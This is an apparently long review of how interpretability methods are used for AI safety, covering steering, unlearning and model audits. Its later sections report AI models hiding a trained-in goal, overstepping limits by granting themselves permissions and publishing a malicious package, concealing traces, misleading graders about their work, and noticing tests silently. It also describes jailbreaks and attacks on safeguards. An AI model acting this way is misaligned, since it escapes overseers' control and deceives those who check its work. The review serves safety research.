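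The most surprising use is during fine-tuning, where some training data makes a model more flattering or malicious even when nobody intends it. To limit this, the researchers add the vector for the bad trait to the activations throughout training and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already makes the model show the trait, fitting the data requires less change to the model's weights in that direction. Concept ablation fine-tuning, one of the practice cases for the audit's rules, instead removes an unwanted direction during training.

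In experiments on small open models, this preventive steering limited the growth of the traits with little loss on a test of general knowledge. Subtracting the vector after training also suppressed the traits, but harmed the model's general ability more. This makes sense because the model can adapt to the vector only if it is applied during training.

The assistant axis came from much more open-ended exploration. Lu and colleagues compared activations as models played hundreds of characters, then looked for the first principal component, the direction along which those activations varied most. It ran from the usual helpful assistant to characters quite unlike it, such as ghosts and mystics.

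Models can drift away from the assistant end during long emotional conversations, or when a user pressures them to play someone else. The team's remedy acts only when this happens. If v has length 1 and τ is the lowest acceptable position on the axis, the rule is

h → h + max(0, τ − h·v)v.

For example, if v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), τ = 0.5 and the activation is (0.5, 3, −1), its position on the axis is −0.5. The rule adds v once, giving (1.1, 3, −0.2), whose position is 0.5. It doesn't change activations whose position is already above 0.5. In tests on open models, the rule roughly halved harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks, with almost no loss on standard tests of ability. Steering only when necessary probably explains much of why the loss was so small.

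### When prompting does the job better

The obvious alternative to steering is prompting. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared prompting with several ways of changing activations in four fairly small models. They tried to make the models bring a chosen topic into their responses to 210 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a favourite joke. They measured how often the topic appeared and whether the text still made sense. Activation changes strong enough to work often made the text less coherent, and prompting did better overall.

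AxBench, a larger benchmark published by another team in 2025, produced similar results. It scored each method on whether the output included a given concept, followed the user's instruction and remained fluent. Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning and then the existing steering methods. SAEs, the most elaborate of these steering methods, were not competitive. Simple differences between average activations did well at a separate task, detecting whether a text contained a concept.

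These comparisons are a strong argument against steering as a general way to control chatbots. A company that wants its model to be politer should write a better prompt, or fine-tune the model if the prompt isn't enough. But both studies mostly tested harmless concepts on models that could be expected to follow instructions, and safety problems often arise because a model can't be relied on to do so.

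The clearest example is testing a model that suspects it is being tested. A prompt that insists "this is not a test" might make the model more suspicious, and a realistic scenario is hard to write when the model can recognise text that another AI produced. Steering avoids these problems because it does not depend on persuading the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* could not suggest a method likely to do better for Sonnet 4.5. This is expert opinion rather than a measurement, but the reasoning is persuasive.

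Jailbreaks are another case, since the attacker controls much of the prompt and can try to override the company's instructions. Circuit breakers and the assistant axis both offer protection that the attacker can't simply override through the prompt. The relevant comparison is with fine-tuning and the monitors that companies already use. Circuit breakers outperformed both in their inventors' tests, but Schwinn's attack makes that result hard to trust when attackers have the model's weights.

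An alternative to preventive steering with persona vectors is to improve the training data. If a company can find and remove the examples that cause flattery, it probably should. Steering is more useful when the harmful influence is spread across data that the company needs to keep.

### Classifying the five findings

| Finding | Origin | Highest level | Lineage | Compared with a simpler or standard method |
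|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition (2023) | Goal-directed | 2 | Direct | Worse than prompting for ordinary control; open for testing suspicious models |
| Representation engineering (2023) | Goal-directed | 2 | Direct | Open |
| Circuit breakers (2024) | Goal-directed | 2 | Direct | Better than refusal training and probes in its inventors' tests; later broken |
| Persona vectors (2025) | Goal-directed | 1 | Direct | Open |
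| Assistant axis (2026) | Mixed | 1 | Direct | Open |

Activation addition reaches level 2 because Anthropic used vectors from contrasting prompts in its pre-release assessment of Sonnet 4.5. The team took each vector from the final token of the prompts and applied it everywhere. This differs slightly from the original method, but the calculation is the same.

Representation engineering and circuit breakers reach level 2 through Cygnet. Both could reach level 3 if Cygnet counts as a deployed product, since the protection is part of the model and works whenever anyone uses it. There is good evidence that the company launched Cygnet, but no evidence that customers have used it continuously.

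Four of the five origins are goal-directed, partly because of where the list begins. Activation addition counts as goal-directed, but its basic technique came from the maze study, which isn't one of the 24 findings. If the maze study were included, it would probably count as exploratory. It would also have an indirect link to the Sonnet 4.5 audit, but only if the reader accepts the forum post's conjecture as the missing step.

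## Removing knowledge from a model

Steering works only while someone applies it, so anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the steering vector and access whatever it knew. To remove knowledge permanently, a developer has to change the model's weights. A large model has billions of them, and to help narrow down which to change, researchers proposed a way in 2022 to locate those that hold a given fact. In 2023, another team found that the results were almost no use for choosing which layer to edit.

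### Locating a fact and rewriting it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first investigated where a language model stores facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
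3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put one saved activation back in its place.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activation carried information about the fact. The size of the effect is

effect = p(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − p(Seattle | noise).

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from the MLPs, which process each token separately, and little came from attention heads. They therefore proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

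They tested this by rewriting facts with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats one matrix W in an MLP as a memory that turns a key k, which represents the subject, into a value v = Wk, which represents what the model knows about it. The edit has three steps. The researchers average the key for "Space Needle" over about 50 different contexts to get k\*. They then search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". Finally they change the matrix:

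W → W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The new matrix turns k\* into exactly v\*. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, and including it keeps changes to other memories small. Without C, the output for any other key k would change by (k\*·k)/(k\*·k\*) times the change for k\*. If k\* = (0.6, 0.8), a subject with the key (0.8, −0.6) would be unaffected, but one with the key (1, 0) would get 60 per cent of the change and might move some way towards Paris.

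On a standard editing test, ROME produced the requested answer 99.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, a simple baseline, did about as well, at 99.6 per cent. ROME did better than the rival methods on harder, deliberately false statements. Its edits carried over to rewordings and did not affect similar subjects, while the other methods did only one of these well.

### Does the location predict the best layer to edit?

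ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found the right place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at a layer, used ROME to write a false answer into the same layer, and scored the edit by

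score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

The tracing effect was a poor guide to where edits would succeed. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, meaning that edits tended to be slightly less successful where the effect was larger. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Much of the 94.7 per cent probably comes from the last layer, the only one where the average score fell below 96 per cent.

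ROME worked so well at nearly every layer that there may have been little variation left for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact, which means making the true answer unlikely. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain. The tracing effect never accounted for more than another 3.2 percentage points.

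They suggest this happens because information about a subject builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what another contributes. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing shows which layer happens to hold a fact, but an editor can change the fact at almost any middle layer.

Tracing still helped somewhat, because it pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues caution that they tested only short English statements, on models no larger than GPT-J, and they doubt that interpretability will never improve editing.

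### Scrambling a whole subject

Planning a biological attack takes far more than one fact, so in *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to remove whole areas of dangerous knowledge from models. To measure that knowledge, they first built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cyberattacks and chemistry. Experts wrote questions close to dangerous knowledge and left out anything too sensitive to publish. As a check, the team kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions private and found that a model scored similarly on these and the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

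Their unlearning method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), builds on representation engineering. It fine-tunes the model to minimise

L = ‖h′ − c·u‖² + α‖h′ − h‖²,

where h and h′ are the original and retrained activations at a chosen layer, as in the loss for circuit breakers. The first term applies to dangerous text, such as research papers on pathogens, and pulls the activations towards a random direction u of length 1, multiplied by a number c. The second applies to ordinary Wikipedia text and holds the activations where they were. Both are averages over tokens, and α sets the balance between them.

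Suppose dangerous text produces the activation h = (2, 1, 1), with u = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and c = 10. The target is then cu = (8, 6, 0), which is about four times as long as h and unrelated to what h represents. Later layers can't extract much useful information from such an activation, so the model can't use its knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | General knowledge (MMLU) | Conversation (MT-Bench) |
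|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Guessing would score 25 per cent on WMDP, so most of the measurable knowledge disappeared, while general knowledge fell by one or two points. Three earlier unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr. One lowered the model's biology score only to 43.8 per cent and also reduced its conversation score to 1.43.

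The averages don't show the damage to related subjects. Zephyr also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which doctors and network administrators need. In an experiment where the team used RMU to remove knowledge of international and professional law, accuracy on jurisprudence fell from 71.3 to 37.0 per cent.

RMU relies less on an understanding of the model than its origins suggest. The first version, called CUT, used a steering vector meant to make the model respond like a novice. Further tests showed that the benefit came from making the activations larger, whatever their direction, so Li and colleagues replaced the steering vector with a random one, with no loss in performance. They chose the layer by trying those from the third to the last and keeping the one that worked best, rather than by tracing.

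### Unlearning through sparse autoencoder features

A developer cannot tell from a random direction what the model has lost. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) hoped that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features would make removal easier to inspect, because each feature should stand for something recognisable. They tested two small Gemma models on the WMDP biology questions. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. For the first model, this left 172 of the 1,273 questions.

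One feature responded to text about natural selection, mutation and fitness. The team tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99 per cent. Setting it to about −20 wherever it was active moved nearly all the probability to a wrong answer. Removing the concept from the activation therefore didn't remove the knowledge, and the researchers had to push the activation in the opposite direction, which is closer to steering than to erasure.

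By intervening on 10 or more features at once, Farrell and colleagues could lower the WMDP score about as far as RMU did. This harmed the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, but harmed its predictions of ordinary web text less. They also tested whether the meaning of the features mattered, by using the chosen features to determine when to intervene but pushing along random features instead. This worked much less well in the newer Gemma model but just as well in the older one, so in the older model the chosen features were useful mainly as detectors of biology.

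Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the SAEs or the intervention method would have to change a great deal. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) is more optimistic, and *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) examines one of the changes they had suggested investigating.

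### Removed or only hidden?

The SAE method doesn't change the weights, so Farrell and colleagues acknowledged that the knowledge was still in them. RMU does change them, and the Center for AI Safety's post *The WMDP Benchmark* presented unlearning as a way to "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether". Li and colleagues had some evidence for this. Probes trained on the treated models' activations answered the questions only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreak broke the original Yi model in under 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the treated one after 2,500.

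Later studies nevertheless recovered much of the supposedly removed knowledge from models treated with RMU and similar methods. *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, a LessWrong post, found that RMU works mostly by flooding the activations with junk. Li and colleagues had already reported that further training on the removed subject restored the knowledge.

The test scores also suggest scrambling. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the WMDP biology questions. A model that knew no biology but used this trick would outscore all three models that Li and colleagues treated. When Farrell and colleagues applied RMU to Gemma, the model chose option A for 62 per cent of the questions, up from 25 per cent. This looks more like a failure to process the questions than a lack of knowledge.

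Hidden knowledge and the attack on circuit breakers are both problems mainly when anyone can download the weights. Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that keep their models on their own servers and can apply it as the last step before release.

In 2026, researchers were still trying to make unlearning last. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that later training easily reverses RMU's changes because they lie along the directions in which activations vary most. It instead makes changes along directions in which they vary less. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) replaces RMU's squared distance with a cosine. It draws on evidence that a model stores facts in largely the same places after developers turn it into a chatbot.

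Knowing where a model stores knowledge may still help in removing it. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) guides the removal with a method for finding circuits, and reports better results than existing methods. It also reports that existing methods fail when the model is compressed to 4 bits, which rounds every weight to one of 16 levels. Rounding can easily undo a small change. If the levels are 0.1 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, both values become 0.3. The new method may be an exception to what Hase and colleagues found, but the paper tests it only on multiple-choice questions.

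*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) uses activation patching, a method closely related to causal tracing, to measure how deep unlearning goes. This may suit the technique better than its earlier use, since tracing was always a way to find information in activations.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

To keep models from learning dangerous information that they could later reveal, O'Brien and colleagues, at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, removed text related to biological threats from the training data. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their filter first searches each document for terms from a blocklist. In the full version, a small classifier then determines which documents to drop among those with at least two of the terms. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed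 for training. The strictest version used the blocklist alone and dropped 8 to 9 per cent of documents.

The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. The main test was whether someone with the weights could teach them the missing material. The models resisted this through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues report that developers' earlier safeguards fail within a few hundred steps. Their own experiments compared filtering with circuit breakers. Even training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breakers, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

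O'Brien and colleagues didn't test RMU, so they haven't directly shown that filtering beats it. But they chose circuit breakers because earlier comparisons had found them the hardest to undo, so RMU would probably have done no better. The result is awkward for interpretability because filtering requires no knowledge of a model's internals.

A company that filters training data has to decide what to leave out before an expensive training run, and it can't apply the method to an existing model. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. Circuit breakers resisted this, and combining them with filtering gave the broadest protection, though one attack that combined retraining with supplied text defeated every defense. Also teaching the model false biology didn't improve protection.

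Several leading developers have said they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues note that none explains exactly what it removed or how well this worked. There is even less evidence for unlearning, since none of these papers documents a company using RMU, ROME or SAE features on a frontier model before releasing it. The nearest case is the Center for AI Safety's *Zephyr RMU*, a publicly downloadable copy of the small Zephyr model treated with RMU.

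### Classifying the three findings

| Finding | Origin | Highest level | Lineage | Compared with a simpler or standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing with ROME (2022) | Exploratory | 1 | Indirect | ROME similar to fine-tuning on a standard test, better on a harder one; tracing little help in choosing a layer |
| RMU (2024) | Goal-directed | 1 | Direct | Better than three earlier unlearning methods; open against data filtering |
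| Unlearning through SAE features (2024) | Goal-directed | 1 | Direct | Similar removal to RMU, with similar or larger side effects |

Meng and colleagues did not name a safety task, and they presented ROME as a test of their hypothesis about how models store facts. A reader could call the origin mixed, because they also compared ROME with other editing methods.

RMU stays at level 1 because Zephyr RMU is a research copy and the original Zephyr remained available. RMU would get indirect credit for Gray Swan's Cygnet only if the inventors of circuit breakers, who include RMU co-author Andy Zou, stated that they had built on RMU.

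Causal tracing reaches level 1 only through RMU. Li and colleagues say they used Meng and colleagues' idea that a model's representations encode knowledge of the world. They changed only the MLPs, "as those encode knowledge in the model". They therefore chose the type of component based on where a model stores facts, but found the layer by trial and error. If indirect credit doesn't count, causal tracing belongs at level 0.

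## Audits of models before release and after incidents

Developers use unlearning to remove knowledge they already want gone, but an auditor has to find the problem first and may not know whether there is one. To test whether auditors could find such a problem, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a secret goal in 2025 and asked four teams to discover it.

### The auditing game

The goal concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring ones. Reward models have flaws, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them instead of helping its users. Marks's team trained the model in the game to do this, using a method described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model. The team first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which supposedly found that all reward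 models share 52 preferences. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as a preference against advising people to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal why. The model also acted on some of the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just 47 habits.

Three teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found that goal. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, as an ordinary customer can, and did not find it.

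The winning teams used prompts that provoked odd behaviour, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A team could ask the model an innocent question, use an SAE to see which features were active while it answered, and find the documents about the Oxford study by looking up the texts that activated those features most.

One objection to that route is that the SAE was only an elaborate way to search the training data. Later experiments mostly support this objection. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model but failed with one trained on data that left out the planted documents. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents a plain text search of the data containing those documents, the agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

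Even so, searching works only if the auditor looks in the right place. Agents that could search all of the model's training data did worse than agents limited to the early part, which contained the documents. Those with full access tended to assume the problem came from later training and spent their time there. Outside a game, there may also be no revealing document to find. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the data behind a real case of misalignment might be extremely rare, or that no particular data might be responsible.

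### Attribution graphs and a wrong calculator

An attribution graph starts from one output, such as a single word, and works backwards to the features that contributed to it. If a feature has strength f, its contribution to the output's score s is roughly

f × ∂s/∂f,

where ∂s/∂f is the rate at which the score rises as the feature gets stronger. A feature with strength 2 and a rate of 1.5 would contribute about 3. Similar calculations between pairs of features supply the connections in the graph. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs to show that Claude Haiku 3.5 considers possible rhymes before it starts the line that needs them.

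In its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an attribution graph to investigate why the model sometimes ignored the results of its own tools. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

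The graph showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem, so the model had worked out its answer before it used the tool. When it wrote its reply, it drew on both its own number and the tool's, and gave more weight to its own. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produced descriptions that mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. This diagnosis is less alarming than deliberate deception, and it suggests a different remedy, because training a model to be more honest might not stop it from favoring its own arithmetic over the tool's result.

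### Persona features and activation oracles

OpenAI's misaligned-persona features came out of research on emergent misalignment, the general misbehaviour that can follow from narrow bad training. In 2025, an OpenAI team gave GPT-4o such training and used an SAE to compare its activations before and after. The team called the feature that best explained the change a "toxic persona", because it was active on text about morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's behaviour. An auditor could monitor this feature during training as an early warning, but the documented use is a research demonstration.

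An activation oracle answers questions about a model's activations in ordinary language, whereas SAE features and attribution graphs need an expert to interpret them. Karvonen and colleagues, who named the method in 2025, trained a language model to answer questions such as "What language is this text in?" when given an activation. The researchers knew the answers to the training questions because they knew which text had produced each activation. They found that oracles answered better if they had first learned to reconstruct text from activations.

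The question can skew an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built some of their own oracles and found that simple rewording could change the scores by 10 per cent in either direction. When they asked one about a model's answer on how to bypass electronic locks, it produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They used a basic training recipe, so better oracles may be more reliable. A deeper problem is that a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests an answer, and the auditor must already suspect something to ask it.

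### How an NLA learns to describe activations

NLAs describe an activation without needing a question about it. The activation verbalizer, which writes the description, starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one of the prompt's tokens. The activation reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from the description alone, is another copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from. For the Claude models in the main tests, that layer was two-thirds of the way up.

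Training minimises L, the average of the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between an activation h and the reconstructor's copy ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

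The verbalizer and reconstructor both start as copies of the model. Without further training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it hasn't been trained to take an activation in place of a word. The team therefore gives both models a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at random points and lists what a language model would probably be attending to there. The team trains the verbalizer to write these lists from the activations at the same points, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. This brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

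The verbalizer then trains by reinforcement learning. It writes descriptions of new activations and gets a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖² for each, so descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction become more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. The FVE reaches 0.6 to 0.8. It rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 would add about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

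L does not require the description to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. Some early runs without a warm start did degenerate into garbled text while their FVE rose. To check the finished NLAs, the team shuffled the points in each description, paraphrased the description or translated it into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, which is good evidence that the meaning of the words carries most of the information. But the writing got worse during training.

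The warm start may also introduce bias. Opus 4.5 never sees the activations, so its lists are guesses about what another model might be doing, and the verbalizer is trained on those guesses first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### The replies in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user's English message that mentioned vodka. It still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word "vodka" was not the cause.

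The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared. They suggested that the model had treated the user as a native Russian speaker, based on very slight clues. The team then examined five conversations where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. In every case, the language of the eventual reply appeared in the descriptions long before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. If the NLA had been naming languages at random, its descriptions would have mentioned the wrong ones too.

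This led the team to suspect that partly translated training data was the cause. If someone translated Russian conversations into English but forgot to translate the replies, the resulting training examples would pair English messages with Russian replies. To predict those replies, a model would have to learn to guess a user's native language from whatever traces survived translation. The researchers searched the training data and found examples with this fault.

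An engineer could have found the fault without an NLA by running a language detector over the data and listing every example whose message and reply were in different languages. The language switching alone might have suggested this check. But a model might switch languages for several reasons, and the NLA's descriptions pointed to one of them before anyone searched the data. The NLA probably saved time, though nobody has measured how much.

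Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a similar result for a stranger fault. Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave a wrong answer, such as 48, to a mathematics problem even though its written calculations kept reaching 24. They had suspected that it had memorised problems with incorrect answers, and NLAs helped them trace the behaviour to the model's training data.

### False details and high costs

NLA descriptions contain false statements at a substantial rate, and more training didn't reduce that rate. One description of the rhyming couplet about a rabbit wrongly said that the text included the words "Wearing my white jacket". The team trusted recurring themes more than details, and its checks supported this practice.

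Auditors can easily catch an invented quotation by checking the original text, but they have no such check for the kind of claim they care about most, such as that the model intended to cheat. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. A probe or an SAE is less likely to do this because its calculation is much simpler. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words, such as the trigger for a sleeper agent's bad behaviour.

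Auditors can't practically describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens because it takes too much compute, and records of AI agents at work are often longer. Training also takes a lot of compute. For a 27-billion-parameter open model from Google, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

### Measuring unspoken suspicion

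Auditors have mainly used NLAs to find out whether a model treats a situation as a test without saying so. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and expressed no suspicion, but an NLA description included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

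To measure this across many tests, the team took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had another model read the NLA description of each token. If any description mentioned a test or benchmark, the team counted the response as showing awareness of being tested.

| Source of the responses | Counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
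| Ordinary Claude.ai conversations | Under 1% |

The model never voiced suspicion in the test for destructive actions. The measure exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of these no response mentioned being tested. As expected, the measure rose when researchers steered the model towards recognising tests, fell when they steered it away, and fell or stayed the same when they rewrote prompts to be more realistic.

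These percentages don't show how strongly the model suspected a test. A response counts as aware if any one of 50 descriptions mentions testing, so the result depends on the number of tokens described. If descriptions wrongly mentioned a test for one token in a thousand, about 5 per cent of responses would count as aware by mistake. The measure can also miss many aware responses. In the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model stated openly, because the statement was a small part of a long response and few of the 50 tokens fell near it.

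A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. The team prefers NLAs because a follow-up question might lead the model to notice clues it had missed earlier, and because a deceptive model might lie. These reasons are sensible, but the team didn't compare the two methods, and it acknowledges that a probe might also work.

### NLAs in the auditing game

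Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the hidden goal. As the auditor, they used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original game. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text without the planted documents. With the NLA but no access to the training data, the agent found the goal in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, according to Anthropic. Without the NLA, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools.

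In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and read in the NLA's descriptions that adding chocolate was a known bias of reward models. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's habits. The SAE didn't reliably help the agent in any version of the test.

Most attempts still failed. If attempts were independent, five of them at 13 per cent each would include at least one success about half the time, but somebody would then have to recognise the correct report among several wrong ones. The NLA mainly helped to explain the model's odd habits and didn't help the agent find significantly more of them.

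Two choices probably made the result look better than an auditor should expect with an unfamiliar model. The team trained its NLA at the layer where earlier research had found that this model represented the biases of reward models. NLAs trained at the later layer used for other Claude models mentioned individual habits but not reward models. The team also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. This was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it favoured the method being tested.

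NLAs improved on the baseline for auditing agents that could search all the training data. They gave no benefit to agents that searched only the part containing the planted documents, and were almost a distraction.

### Mythos Preview and the limits of a pre-release audit

Anthropic also used NLAs and SAEs in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case from internal testing in which the model added code to a file to give itself a permission it lacked, then removed the traces and described the removal as innocent tidying. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time, and an activation verbalizer produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection". In another case, the model had to complete a task without macros, which are small stored programs. It used one anyway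 and added a line to its script declaring that it hadn't. According to the NLA descriptions, that line was a way to mislead whoever graded the work.

In both cases, the misconduct was visible in the model's actions, and the interpretability tools added evidence about intent. Intent matters because carelessness and concealment require different remedies. According to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic described the final one as "greatly improved". Anthropic judged in its risk report that Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released. The concealment findings didn't prevent the release, and nothing in these accounts links them to the improvement. The clearest effect of an NLA on training is still the discovery of faulty data for Opus 4.6.

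Later system cards have used behavioural tests to examine some of the same concerns. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how often models reason their way to convenient conclusions, and the card for Mythos 5.2 reports how well that model solves problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Investigating the break-ins of 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four such incidents and examines three in depth.

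The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, whose task was to break into an invented company's network and retrieve a secret piece of text. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

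Anthropic at first largely accepted those statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote. By then it had also examined the model's activations with NLAs and a simpler tool, the T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word.

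The results were suggestive but weak. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these, or 19 per cent, NLA descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real. This figure is hard to interpret without a control showing how often NLA descriptions indicate that a genuine simulation is real. The T-lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar control sentences.

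Anthropic also looked for signs that the model was making excuses. Its investigators stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be causing harm. In 4 per cent of the answers in which the model denied this, the NLA repeatedly described it as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the NLA may only have been describing that text.

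A second incident, involving an unreleased research model, allowed a better comparison. The model wrote in 225 answers that it would not attack a real target, then continued its task in 210 of them. The NLA repeatedly indicated rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If that comparison rests on the other 15 answers, it is very weak evidence, because at a rate of 10 in 210 one would expect no cases among 15 answers about half the time.

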